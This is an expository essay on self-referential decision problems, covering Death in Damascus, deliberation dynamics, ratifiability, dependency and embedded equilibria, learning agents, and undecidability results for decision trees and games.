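This happens in a version of Death in Damascus, the problem in which Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the agent will be. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought it into decision theory in the 1970s. Here the agent is in Damascus and can travel to Aleppo, and she believes that Death is never wrong. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and the journey costs 1. Let p be her credence, or degree of belief, that she will go to Aleppo. Since she trusts Death's prediction, p is also her credence that he is waiting there. On the causal formula, her options are worth

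Aleppo: 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p

Damascus: 10p.

Suppose she is fairly sure she will stay, so p = 0.1. Aleppo is then worth 8 and Damascus 1, and she concludes that she should go. But if this conclusion raises p to 0.9, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9, so she should stay. Accepting either conclusion gives her evidence against it. The two options are equally good only when 9 − 10p = 10p, which gives p = 0.45 and a value of 4.5 for each.

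An evidential theorist doesn't have this difficulty. Given that the agent goes to Aleppo, Death is there and she gets −1; given that she stays in Damascus, he is there and she gets 0. Neither figure depends on p, so she stays and expects to die. The causal theorist's tree starts with a chance node for Death's location, and the probability at that node stops being correct once the agent solves the tree and believes the answer.

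### Skyrms's dynamics of deliberation

Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), has the agent move gradually towards the option that looks best. At any moment she is in a state of indecision, which is a set of probabilities for her own acts. She then does the following:

1. She calculates the expected utility of each act, using her present probabilities.
2. She calculates the value of her state of indecision, which is the average of those utilities, weighted by how likely she is to perform each act.
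3. She raises the probability of any act that is worth more than this average, and lowers the others to make room.
4. She treats the new probabilities as evidence, recalculates, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

The rule that the web page *Deliberation Dynamics* simulates is called Nash dynamics. The amount by which an act A beats the average is its covetability, cov(A), which is zero if A doesn't beat it. The new probability of A is

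(k · P(A) + cov(A)) / (k + sum of all covetabilities),

where k measures the agent's caution. With k = 20 and a starting credence of 0.2 that she will go to Aleppo, her deliberation begins like this:

| Round | p | Aleppo | Damascus | State of indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5.67 | 3.33 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 5.19 | 3.81 | 4.34 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 4.42 |

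She approaches 0.45, where neither act does better than the average, so she has no reason to move. This is a fixed point, meaning that further reasoning doesn't change it.

Other rules have the same fixed points. Pacuit's *Models of Strategic Reasoning* (2012), a set of lecture slides on Skyrms's theory, describes rules that "seek the good". Such a rule raises the probability of an act only if that act is worth more than the status quo, and it raises the total probability of all such acts if there are any. According to Pacuit, the fixed points of every such rule are the states of indecision that no act improves on.

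But the agent may never reach a fixed point. If she is much less cautious, with k = 1, her credence goes from 0.2 to 0.84, then to 0.11, then to 0.87, and ends up swinging between about 0.10 and 0.88. In this problem, her credence settles only if she changes it slowly, and even then she has not strictly made a decision.

### When a fixed point exists

With two acts, a graph is enough to prove that a fixed point exists. Let f(p) be the agent's new credence after one round of reasoning from p. Since f(p) always lies between zero and one, its curve starts on or above the diagonal f(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, and any point where it does is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of acts.

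The argument depends on continuity, meaning that a small change in credence produces only a small change in the response. Continuity fails for an agent who becomes certain of whichever act looks better. Below 0.45 she jumps to p = 1, and above it she jumps to p = 0. If she breaks the tie at 0.45 in favour of Damascus, she jumps to 0 from there too, so no credence is a fixed point. Letting her hold any credence when the acts are tied restores the fixed point, as in Shizuo Kakutani's generalization of Brouwer's theorem.

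The predictor's response can also be discontinuous. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. Let p be the probability that she chooses Aleppo. When p is 0.5 or less, Death is in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better and p rises. When p is above 0.5, Death is in Aleppo, so p falls. No value of p is a fixed point, however gradually the agent changes her mind.

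Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, thinks we can set such predictors aside because the laws of nature are plausibly continuous, and no physical system that obeys continuous laws could respond in this way. Bell and colleagues argue more practically that even someone with a program's source code may be unable to extract its exact probabilities of acting, but can estimate them by running it many times, and these estimates will vary smoothly. Both reasons are good, but a continuous response can still be very steep. The agent may then have a fixed point that she can't stay at, because a tiny error in her credence sends her far from it.

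### Jeffrey's ratifiability

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if performing it would be at least as good as performing any other, judged by the probabilities she would assign if she had finally decided on it.

This separates deciding from acting, since she has to consider deciding on one thing and then doing another. In Death in Damascus, her decision settles where Death is:

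| | Has decided on Aleppo | Has decided on Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | −1 | 9 |
| Stays in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Neither decision is ratifiable, because if she has decided on Aleppo, Damascus would be better by 11, and if she has decided on Damascus, Aleppo would be better by 9.

Jeffrey was an evidential theorist who wanted his theory to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. With a 90% reliable predictor, someone who has decided on the closed box alone expects $900,000 from taking it and $901,000 from taking both, so her decision isn't ratifiable. Someone who has decided on both boxes expects $101,000 from taking them and $100,000 from taking the closed box alone, so her decision is ratifiable. The test agrees with causal decision theory here, but in the Damascus case no option passes it unless the agent can decide on something other than a city.

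### What to do when neither act is better

Arntzenius starts from a maxim he names after the singer Edith Piaf, that a rational person won't make a choice when she can tell in advance that she will wish she hadn't. He argues that evidential theorists violate it. His example is Mary, who faces a small Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor. Box B contains $1, and box A contains $10 if the predictor expected her to take it alone. On the evidential formula, box A alone is worth $9 and both boxes are worth $2, so she types "A" into a computer. Before anyone acts on her instruction, she sees what the boxes contain and no longer fully trusts her memory of what she typed. Whether box A holds $10 or nothing, she will wish she had asked for both, and she could have known this before she started.

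Causal theorists pass this test, because their values for the two acts don't change on average when they expect to learn more. But Arntzenius thinks the instability in Death in Damascus is a problem for them, since the agent regrets the decision to go to Aleppo as soon as she makes it. His solution is to change what counts as a decision. A rational agent ends her deliberation with credences at a fixed point, which in this case are 0.45 and 0.55. He calls this a mixed decision, in which she neither tosses a coin nor settles on a city. If she later finds herself on the road to Aleppo, the theory doesn't cover whether she should have been there.

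Joyce agrees that she should deliberate until she reaches the fixed point, but disagrees about what happens next. Her leanings are free evidence about where Death is, so she shouldn't act on a calculation that ignores them. Once she has taken all of this evidence into account, both acts are worth 4.5, and she may simply pick one. Picking Aleppo will give her new evidence that Death is there, but in Joyce's view this doesn't show that she picked irrationally. He also doubts that it would help to treat her decision as a literal lottery between the two acts, because somebody might penalize her for randomizing, and she could ignore the result.

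In 2007 Andy Egan published a case in which Joyce's view seems to permit too much. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. If his credence that he is a psychopath equals his credence p that he will press, pressing is worth 10 − 100p. The two options are therefore equally good at p = 0.1, which is the fixed point. According to Joyce, Paul may then do either, but most people think he plainly shouldn't press.

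Mixed decisions don't clearly do better. Plommer objects in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) that for many of Egan's cases they depend on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

Arif Ahmed's objection in *Dicing with Death* (2014) applies to both. Suppose the agent in Damascus can pay 0.2 to choose her city by a coin toss that Death can't predict. The toss gives her an even chance of surviving and an even chance of having to travel, so it is worth 5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 4.3. At the fixed point, each city is worth 4.5 on the causal formula, so she refuses the toss. The toss is never her best option, because it is worth 0.2 less than the average of the two cities whatever her credence is. Yet if she chooses for herself, she is certain that Death will be waiting. Ahmed thinks it is obviously better to hide from someone who can't predict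 where you will go than from someone who can.

A causal theorist can answer that Death is already in one city or the other, and that the coin doesn't move him. Two-boxers give the same answer in Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to accept here, where the agent turns down an even chance of survival to save 0.2. Ahmed's objection would lose its force if Death knew only the agent's probabilities and not her act. She could then go to Aleppo with probability 0.45 and actually get 4.5 on average, and the coin wouldn't be worth the 0.2.

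Ahmed has also used the regret objection against causal decision theory. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) report in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that he has constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads to inconsistent choices over time and evidential decision theory doesn't. Arntzenius's example shows the reverse, so a ban on foreseeable regret is unlikely to decide between the two theories.

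### Agents that learn by trial and error

An agent may also reach a fixed point without deliberating. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, programs that estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The learners face policy-dependent problems, in which the rewards vary with the learner's own probabilities of choosing each action.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the learner still takes is the best available given that policy. They assume that the learner takes the highest-rated actions with a probability that approaches one, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the learner converged to a policy under which some other action earned more, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would move away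 from that policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to always take only the closed box, but on any one occasion taking both earns 5 more. A learner that nearly always takes one box will notice this when it experiments, and will take both more often. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both, so the learner can't converge to the best policy. To settle on one box, it would have to stop experimenting before it found out what taking both earned.

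They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, though the learner may be unable to reach it. Some learners almost always choose the action with the highest estimate and explore the other actions at random, less and less often. In Death in Damascus, such a learner heavily favours one city at any time, and Death is nearly always there. The only ratifiable policy is a mixture of the two cities, so the learner's policy never converges.

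A softmax learner does better, because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the learner favours the action with the higher estimate, and it falls as learning goes on. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability a, Aleppo earns 10 − 5a on average and Damascus earns 10a. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is also the best policy. In at least 20,000 runs for each rate of temperature decrease, the learners reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, but often missed it when the temperature fell fast.

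Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each equally often, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that a slowly cooling softmax learner almost surely never converges on this problem. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In their simulations, one type of learner kept switching between the three moves, staying with each for longer and longer.

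A learner that reaches a ratifiable policy may still fall slightly short of the best one. If Death responds only to probabilities and the journey costs 1, going to Aleppo with probability p earns

p(9 − 10p) + (1 − p)10p = 19p − 20p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 0.475, where it is 4.5125, compared with 4.5 for the ratifiable policy of 0.45. But at 0.475, Damascus earns 4.75 and Aleppo 4.25, so a value-based learner would start going to Aleppo less often. Bell and colleagues mention that a learner could in principle avoid this problem by estimating how much each whole policy earns instead. This is the learner's equivalent of choosing among complete plans.

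### Dependency equilibria

When two people deliberate about each other, a fixed point has to suit them both. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect, and the payoffs to either of them are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Defects | 3 | 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If each treats the other's choice as independent of her own, the only stable outcome is for both to defect. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of independent strategies in which neither player has a reason to change hers.

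Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, drops the independence. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution P over both players' acts in which every act that has positive probability is the best for the player concerned, when she calculates with probabilities conditional on her own acts. For one player, the value of act a is

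Σ P(b | a) · u(a, b),

summed over the other player's acts b. Suppose the joint probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If a player cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability (3/8) / (1/2) = 3/4, so cooperating is worth 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/4, so defecting is worth 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. The same holds for the other player, so the distribution is a dependency equilibrium.

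The distribution in the table is the case t = 1/2 of a family described in *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games* (Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz, 2025), where t is a number between zero and one. Both players cooperate with probability t(1 + t)/2, both defect with probability (1 − t)(2 − t)/2, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability t(1 − t)/2. Each player's expected payoff is 1 + t. At t = 0 both defect, and at t = 1 both cooperate.

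At t = 1 neither player ever defects, so probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined. Spohn therefore requires the distribution to be the limit of distributions in which every outcome has positive probability and the conditional probabilities have the required values.

Mutual defection is the only one of these equilibria that is ratifiable. In the example, a player who supposes that she has decided to cooperate assigns probability 3/4 to the other player cooperating. At that probability, defecting would be worth 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5, while cooperating is worth 1.5. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, an older concept that also allows the players' acts to be dependent, uses essentially the same test. A mediator draws a pair of acts at random and tells each player only her own act. The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player can expect to gain by departing from the act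 she is given. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection passes this test.

Spohn first thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 but dismissed them because they seemed to require each player's act to cause the other's. He later decided that a common cause was enough, as in his treatment of Newcomb's problem. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out that the two prisoners may have committed crimes together for years before the police separated them, with time to influence each other's ways of thinking, and that they needn't forget this in their cells. Such a history makes correlated beliefs reasonable for some pairs of people, but it doesn't satisfy a causal theorist who thinks that a player's choice can't affect what her partner was already disposed to do.

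### How many dependency equilibria there are

Spohn also proved that any outcome at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose each player thinks that if she does her part in such an outcome, the other will too, and that otherwise the other will play the Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) extends the theorem to games in which players are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. He uses it to study whether agents in distant parts of the universe, who can never interact, could have reason to cooperate.

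Mathematicians have since described the whole set. When two players have two acts each, a joint distribution consists of four probabilities that sum to one, so the space of distributions has three dimensions. Each player must find her two acts equally good, which gives one equation per player and leaves a curve. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, prove that for nearly all payoffs, if the players have d₁, d₂, …, dₙ acts, the equilibrium equations reduce the dimension by d₁ + … + dₙ − n. For three players with two acts each, the dimension falls from seven to four. By contrast, such games usually have only finitely many Nash equilibria.

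Dependency equilibrium therefore rules out very little. The prisoner's dilemma has one in which the first player expects a payoff of 2 and the second expects 1. It assigns probability 1/3 each to mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the outcome in which only the first player defects. The players would need some further reason to hold one set of correlated beliefs rather than another.

The number of equilibria also depends on how one treats acts of probability zero. *Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) uses a broader kind of limit, in which the approximating numbers don't have to be probabilities. Under its definition, the outcome where one prisoner certainly cooperates and the other certainly defects is an equilibrium. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome because the cooperator gets 0, while defecting would be worth at least 1.

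Bouyer and colleagues study a narrower concept, in which a graph shows which players' choices may depend on one another. For nearly all payoffs, the equilibria in which every outcome has positive probability either don't exist or form a smooth set. In one of their examples, a three-player game has no Nash equilibrium of this kind but does have equilibria when two of the players may coordinate.

It is less clear how players would reach any of these equilibria. Spohn and colleagues generalize Skyrms's dynamics by letting players revise their conditional beliefs as they deliberate. They describe two classes of revision rules under which deliberation, if it converges at all, may lead to a dependency equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

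### Embedded equilibria

A dependency equilibrium is a single set of beliefs that both players already share about a game they play once. Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to artificial agents that start with different beliefs and learn over time. A standard learning agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, and treats its own policy as outside that environment. An embedded Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each including the agent itself. It predicts its own actions along with everything else, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

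They define two kinds of equilibrium:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and about how its choices are correlated with those of others.
- In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best responses given the similarities that really exist between the agents.

Two copies of the same program can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since each takes its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. The agents needn't be exact copies or able to read each other's code. Meulemans and colleagues show that if an agent considers simpler universes more probable, it will expect some correlation between itself and its environment from the start, because a universe with similar agents takes less information to describe.

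Meulemans and colleagues' main result is that embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided that each gives positive probability to the universe it is actually in. This condition is demanding because that universe contains the agent and all the others trying to predict it. They meet the condition with reflective oracles, which themselves rely on a fixed point.

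The guarantee covers only the subjective kind. The agent learns to predict what actually happens, but it may never test its beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent is convinced that its partner will defect if it does, so it always cooperates. Its partner cooperates for unrelated reasons, and everything the agent observes fits its beliefs. Defecting might have earned it 3 each time instead of 2.

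### Whether the agent can use the tree at a fixed point

At p = 0.45, the agent in Damascus can draw a tree that begins with a 0.45 chance that Death is in Aleppo. When she solves it, she finds that both cities are worth 4.5, so she has no reason to change the 0.45. This is the only root probability for which the tree is still correct after she has reasoned with it.

But the tree doesn't settle where she should go, and it is correct only while she is undecided. If Death has predicted her act, then once she has set out for Aleppo, she should be sure that he is there. The tree remains correct after she acts only if Death responds to her probabilities alone and she lets a random device choose with those probabilities. She can't find the 0.45 by backward induction, which takes the probabilities in a tree as given. Before drawing the tree, she has to solve an equation that relates those probabilities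 to her credence.

She can also reach a fixed point that gives definite advice but leaves her worse off than another fixed point would. Suppose a benefactor, rather than Death, predicts which city she will be in and leaves a prize worth 10 there. Aleppo is now worth 10p − 1 and Damascus 10(1 − p), and there are fixed points at 0, 0.55 and 1. If she starts at p = 0.5, Damascus looks better by 1, so her credence falls to 0, and she stays and gets 10. If she starts at p = 0.6, Aleppo looks better by 1, so her credence rises to 1, and she travels and gets 9. Her final tree in the second case values Aleppo at 9 and Damascus at 0. That tree is correct and usable, and travelling is the best option in it, but it omits the 10 she would have got if she had started with p below 0.55.

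## What has been proved undecidable about decision problems

The agent in Damascus can find the right probability for the root of her tree by solving one equation, but other agents whose reasoning affects their decision problems can't always count on such a method. Logicians and economists have proved that some classes of decision problems have no general method of solution. Partly because "undecidable" has two meanings, these theorems are much narrower than the conclusion people sometimes draw from them, that decisions as such are undecidable.

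### Independent statements and undecidable classes

A single statement is undecidable relative to some axioms if the axioms imply neither the statement nor its negation. Mathematicians also call it independent of the axioms. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the usual axioms of set theory, called ZFC, are consistent, they neither prove nor disprove it.

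A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. An algorithm here is a Turing machine, roughly a computer program with unlimited time and memory. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has an integer solution.

A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense. If one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them answers the question correctly, even if nobody knows which. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) extends the argument to any finite class. Ten questions, for example, have 2¹⁰ possible lists of answers. One of those lists is right, and a program that reads from it decides the class.

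Poonen explains how undecidability implies independence. Suppose a program can list the axioms of a theory and translate each question in a class into a statement whose proof or disproof would answer it. If every such statement could be proved or disproved in the theory, a program could answer any question by listing theorems until it found the answer. So if the class is undecidable, some of the statements are independent of the theory. There must be infinitely many, since a program could store the answers to finitely many exceptions.

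The converse fails, because a decidable class of questions can contain one that is independent of the axioms. The continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, but the class containing only that question is decidable if the question has an answer. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) gives a less artificial example from quantum physics.

### Why finite trees are always solvable

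Finding the best choices in a finite decision tree is decidable when the probabilities and utilities are fractions. A single program can solve every such tree by backward induction, which deals with each node once and only multiplies, adds and compares fractions. A computer can do this arithmetic exactly, so the program always finishes with the right answer, though a large tree may take longer than the age of the universe.

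Finding the best option in a decision tree can be undecidable if the tree has infinitely many branches, if someone has to construct it from a description, or if the numbers in it are harder to compare than fractions. Suppose option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 1 + 2⁻ᵗ if a certain program halts at step t, and exactly 1 if the program never halts. An agent can calculate B's value to as many decimal places as she likes by running the program for long enough. But to know whether B is better than A, she has to know whether the program ever halts. This hardly matters in practice, because if the program is still running after 100 steps, A is worse than B by less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, if it is worse at all.

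An algorithm also needs its input as a finite string of symbols. Most real numbers have no finite description, so no algorithm can take every tree with real-number payoffs as input. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) calls a similar problem in learning theory "trivially undecidable".

### An agent that defies its predictor

The contrary walker does the opposite of whatever she believes she will do. Similarly, a program can run a predictor on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction. This proves that no predictor a program can run will always finish with a correct prediction.

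Suppose there were such a predictor, P. Given the text of any program and an input, P works out whether the program will go left or right on that input. (If the program does neither, P may answer as it likes, as long as it finishes.) Now write a program D that does the following:

1. It receives the text of some program x.
2. It runs P to find out what x would do if x received its own text as input.
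3. If P answers "left", D goes right. If P answers "right", D goes left.

When D is given its own text as input, in step 2 it runs P to predict what D will do with that input. If P outputs "left", D goes right, and if P outputs "right", D goes left, so P is wrong either way. If P never outputs an answer, D never moves, but then P doesn't always finish. So P cannot both always finish and always be correct.

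Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, the diagonal shows what each program does when run on its own text. We build D to differ from every program's entry on that diagonal.

D itself is still quite predictable. If P finishes, so does D, and an observer can find out what D does by running it. Each agent of this kind has some predictor that is right about it, even though no single predictor is right about every agent. An observer can therefore draw a correct decision tree for D, as long as D doesn't run the program used to draw it.

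D must also be able to run P to the end. If P needs an hour and D must move within a minute, D can't carry out step 3. Agents that reason about themselves by proof or by estimate can avoid the argument in other ways.

### Betting on whether a program halts

An agent sees the text of a program and bets on whether it will halt or run forever. She wins 1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Her decision tree has two branches, but no algorithm can determine which branch is worth 1 for every program, because it would have to decide which programs halt.

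Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose such an algorithm existed. Then we could use it to write a program H that takes the text of any program x, halts if x would run forever on its own text, and runs forever if x would halt. Given its own text, H would halt if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

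Turing's proof uses self-reference, but the bet doesn't. The program may have nothing to do with the agent, and her reasoning has no effect on it. If she had an oracle, a device that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs, she would win every halting bet. An oracle wouldn't help a predictor against the contrary program if that program could also use the oracle, because the program would run the improved predictor and again do the opposite of what it predicts.

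A bet on whether one particular program halts shows how the two meanings of "undecidable" differ. Suppose a program lists the theorems of ZFC one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC can't prove this. An agent who bets only on what she can prove in ZFC will never place this bet, although she would win by betting that the program runs forever. Whether the program halts is independent of ZFC, but as a single question it is no harder for an algorithm than any other.

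### Games with a solution that no algorithm can find

In 1957 Michael Rabin described a game with three moves in which one player can always win, but not by following an algorithm. *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies* (Suppes 1958) summarizes the proof. Player I picks a number i, player II sees it and picks j, and player I sees both and picks k. Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, where g is a computable function that both players know. Otherwise player II wins.

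Rabin's theorem concerns functions g whose values form a simple set. A program can list such a set, and infinitely many numbers lie outside it, but no program can list an infinite collection of numbers that are all outside it. Player II wins if he chooses j so that i + j is outside the set, and he always can because there are infinitely many such numbers. But no algorithm f can choose a winning j for every i, because a program could then list i + f(i) for every i, which would be an infinite collection of numbers outside the set.

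The compressible numbers are an example of a simple set, where a number is compressible if some program less than half as long as the number prints it, with both written in binary. Player I's last move names such a program and the number of steps it needs, and he wins if it prints i + j. There are far more long numbers than short programs, so player II can always choose j to make i + j incompressible. But no algorithm can always make this choice for him. If one could, a short program could take an enormous i that is easy to describe, such as a large power of two, run the algorithm to get j, and print i + j, which would make the sum compressible.

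The players' reasoning plays no part in this game. The game is hard because player II has infinitely many options, and to evaluate each one he must know whether any of infinitely many replies would beat it. With a halting oracle, he could find a winning number.

Rabin also proved that player I can exploit an opponent who always uses the same computable strategy. That strategy must give a losing reply to some i, so player I can try pairs of i and k in turn until one wins, and then keep playing that pair.

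Blass's *Complexity of winning strategies* puts an upper limit on how uncomputable such strategies must be. In games where a program can recognize a win once it has happened, one of the players always has a winning strategy that is hyperarithmetical, which roughly means computable with a long enough series of increasingly powerful oracles.

Tashiro (1997), in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*, uses a game with only two moves. The first player chooses a number x, and the second sees it and chooses y. Each number stands for a program, and some also stand for the record of a program's complete run. A computer can check whether y is the record of program x running with x as its input and halting. If it is, the second player pays x. Otherwise, he pays x + y + 1. The first player's costs follow the same rule with x and y exchanged, and both players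 want to pay as little as possible.

If program x halts, the second player should present the record and pay x. If it doesn't, no record exists, so he should choose 0 and pay x + 1. Under backward induction, he therefore presents a record exactly when program x halts, so an algorithm that computed his strategy would decide the halting problem.

Tashiro also proves that an algorithm can check whether any pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium. A player who doesn't present a record does best by choosing 0, so a nonzero number can be a best reply only if it is a record, which an algorithm can check. The equilibria are the pair (0, 0) and any pair of nonzero numbers in which each is a record for the other.

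This contrast between backward induction and Nash equilibrium arises because backward induction requires the second player's best reply to every x, including those the first player won't choose. In Tashiro's equilibria, the second player chooses one number, as if he couldn't see x. As in Rabin's game, self-reference appears only in the proof that no algorithm decides halting.

*Computational Playability of Backward Induction Solutions* (Tashiro, 1997) shows that the second player's strategy is computable if his payoff is a polynomial in x and y with rational coefficients. For each x, one can calculate a bound above which no value of y can be best, then compare the finitely many values that remain. Infinitely many options therefore don't by themselves make a tree unsolvable by algorithm.

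### Players that are programs

Game theorists usually assume that players reason perfectly, without describing how. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) complains that he could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which a move may reveal information. The second part (Binmore, 1988) examines how to model rational players as computing machines.

If the players in a game are programs, each can receive a complete description of the other and try to work out from it what the other will do. In 1990 the economist Luca Anderlini proved that, even with this description, no Turing machine always plays the best reply to its opponent's choice.

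In the game of matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. No program that always finishes can match every opponent whose text it receives, because a mismatcher can run that program on the mismatcher's own text, find out which side it will show, and show the other.

The mismatcher mismatches in order to win, not out of perversity. Anderlini's result likewise holds even if only optimizing machines are allowed. He interprets it as showing that one can't always decide whether a player is rational. The undecidability comes from self-reference, because each player's problem includes a player who is reasoning about that problem. Giving both players a halting oracle would only move the undecidability to a higher level.

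Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* studies players who play the same game repeatedly. If one player's strategy can be carried out by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, then some automaton plays a best response to it. A Turing machine can always find this best response, though there may be no automaton that can. But in many repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can carry out have no best response that any Turing machine can carry out. This can happen even if the opponent isn't modeling the player, since the opponent's moves can depend on hard questions about unrelated programs.

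### An infinite regress of predictions

Even a tiny game can leave a player unable to reach a verdict by logic. Suppose two friends want to meet, either at the lake or in the village, and can't communicate. The first friend's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Second friend goes to the lake | Second friend goes to the village |
|---|---|---|
| First friend goes to the lake | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First friend goes to the village | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

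*Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation* (Hu and Kaneko, 2014) formalizes how such players might reason. Each player accepts an act as a possible decision only if it is a best reply to every act she predicts the other may choose. She must have some prediction, and she assumes the other can predict her decision. She believes the other reasons in the same way about her, and so on without end. Hu and Kaneko express this infinite regress in a logic with a fixed-point operator, which lets one finite formula stand for all the levels.

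They prove that in some games a player cannot derive whether a certain act is a possible decision for her. This happens in every finite two-person game whose Nash equilibria (in unrandomized strategies) are not interchangeable. Equilibria are interchangeable if combining one player's strategy from any equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other always gives an equilibrium. The equilibria in the friends' game are not interchangeable, because combining them can send one friend to the lake and the other to the village, which is not an equilibrium.

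The proof describes two possible situations, one in which both friends decide to go to the lake and one in which both decide to go to the village. Everything the first friend believes about the game and about how people reason is true in both situations. Her beliefs therefore can't imply that the lake is a possible decision, since that is false in the village situation, or that it isn't, since that is false in the lake situation.

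This undecidability is independence, not the failure of an algorithm. The player rejects any act that belongs to no equilibrium and accepts any act that belongs to every maximal interchangeable set of equilibria. Her beliefs leave the remaining acts unsettled, and in a finite game an outsider can list them by computer.

Self-reference alone doesn't cause undecidability. When the equilibria are interchangeable, players go through the same infinite regress and still reach a verdict on every act. Hu and Kaneko conclude that undecidability occurs in a self-referential setting but is caused by discord between the players' payoffs. The friends could resolve the discord by talking, but they couldn't learn from their formal reasoning that they needed to.

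They contrast this with an earlier theorem by Kaneko and Takashi Nagashima about a three-player game. The game's only equilibrium involves irrational numbers, such as √51, that the players' language has no names for. The players all know that an equilibrium exists, but they can't specify it. This result comes from the language's limited vocabulary and involves neither self-reference nor conflict between players.

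### Learning to predict a rational opponent

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young find that players can't learn to predict each other even with unlimited ability to calculate. Their example is a daily game of matching pennies for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, where neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

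Suppose A predicts that B will probably play tails. A wants to match, so he plays tails for certain. If B predicts well, she expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can be right only if somebody randomizes. But a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, her utilities must satisfy

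0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake).

Foster and Young draw the utilities at random from a continuous range before the first game. At any point in the series, B could have arrived at only finitely many predictions, one for each possible history of play. The probability that her utilities satisfy one of the corresponding equations is therefore zero.

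This simple version covers players who care only about today's game, but Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It starts from any finite two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to use each of their acts with some probability. The payoffs are then changed by small random amounts, once, before play begins. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed acts, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play fails to come close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero, so occasional mistakes don't count as failure.

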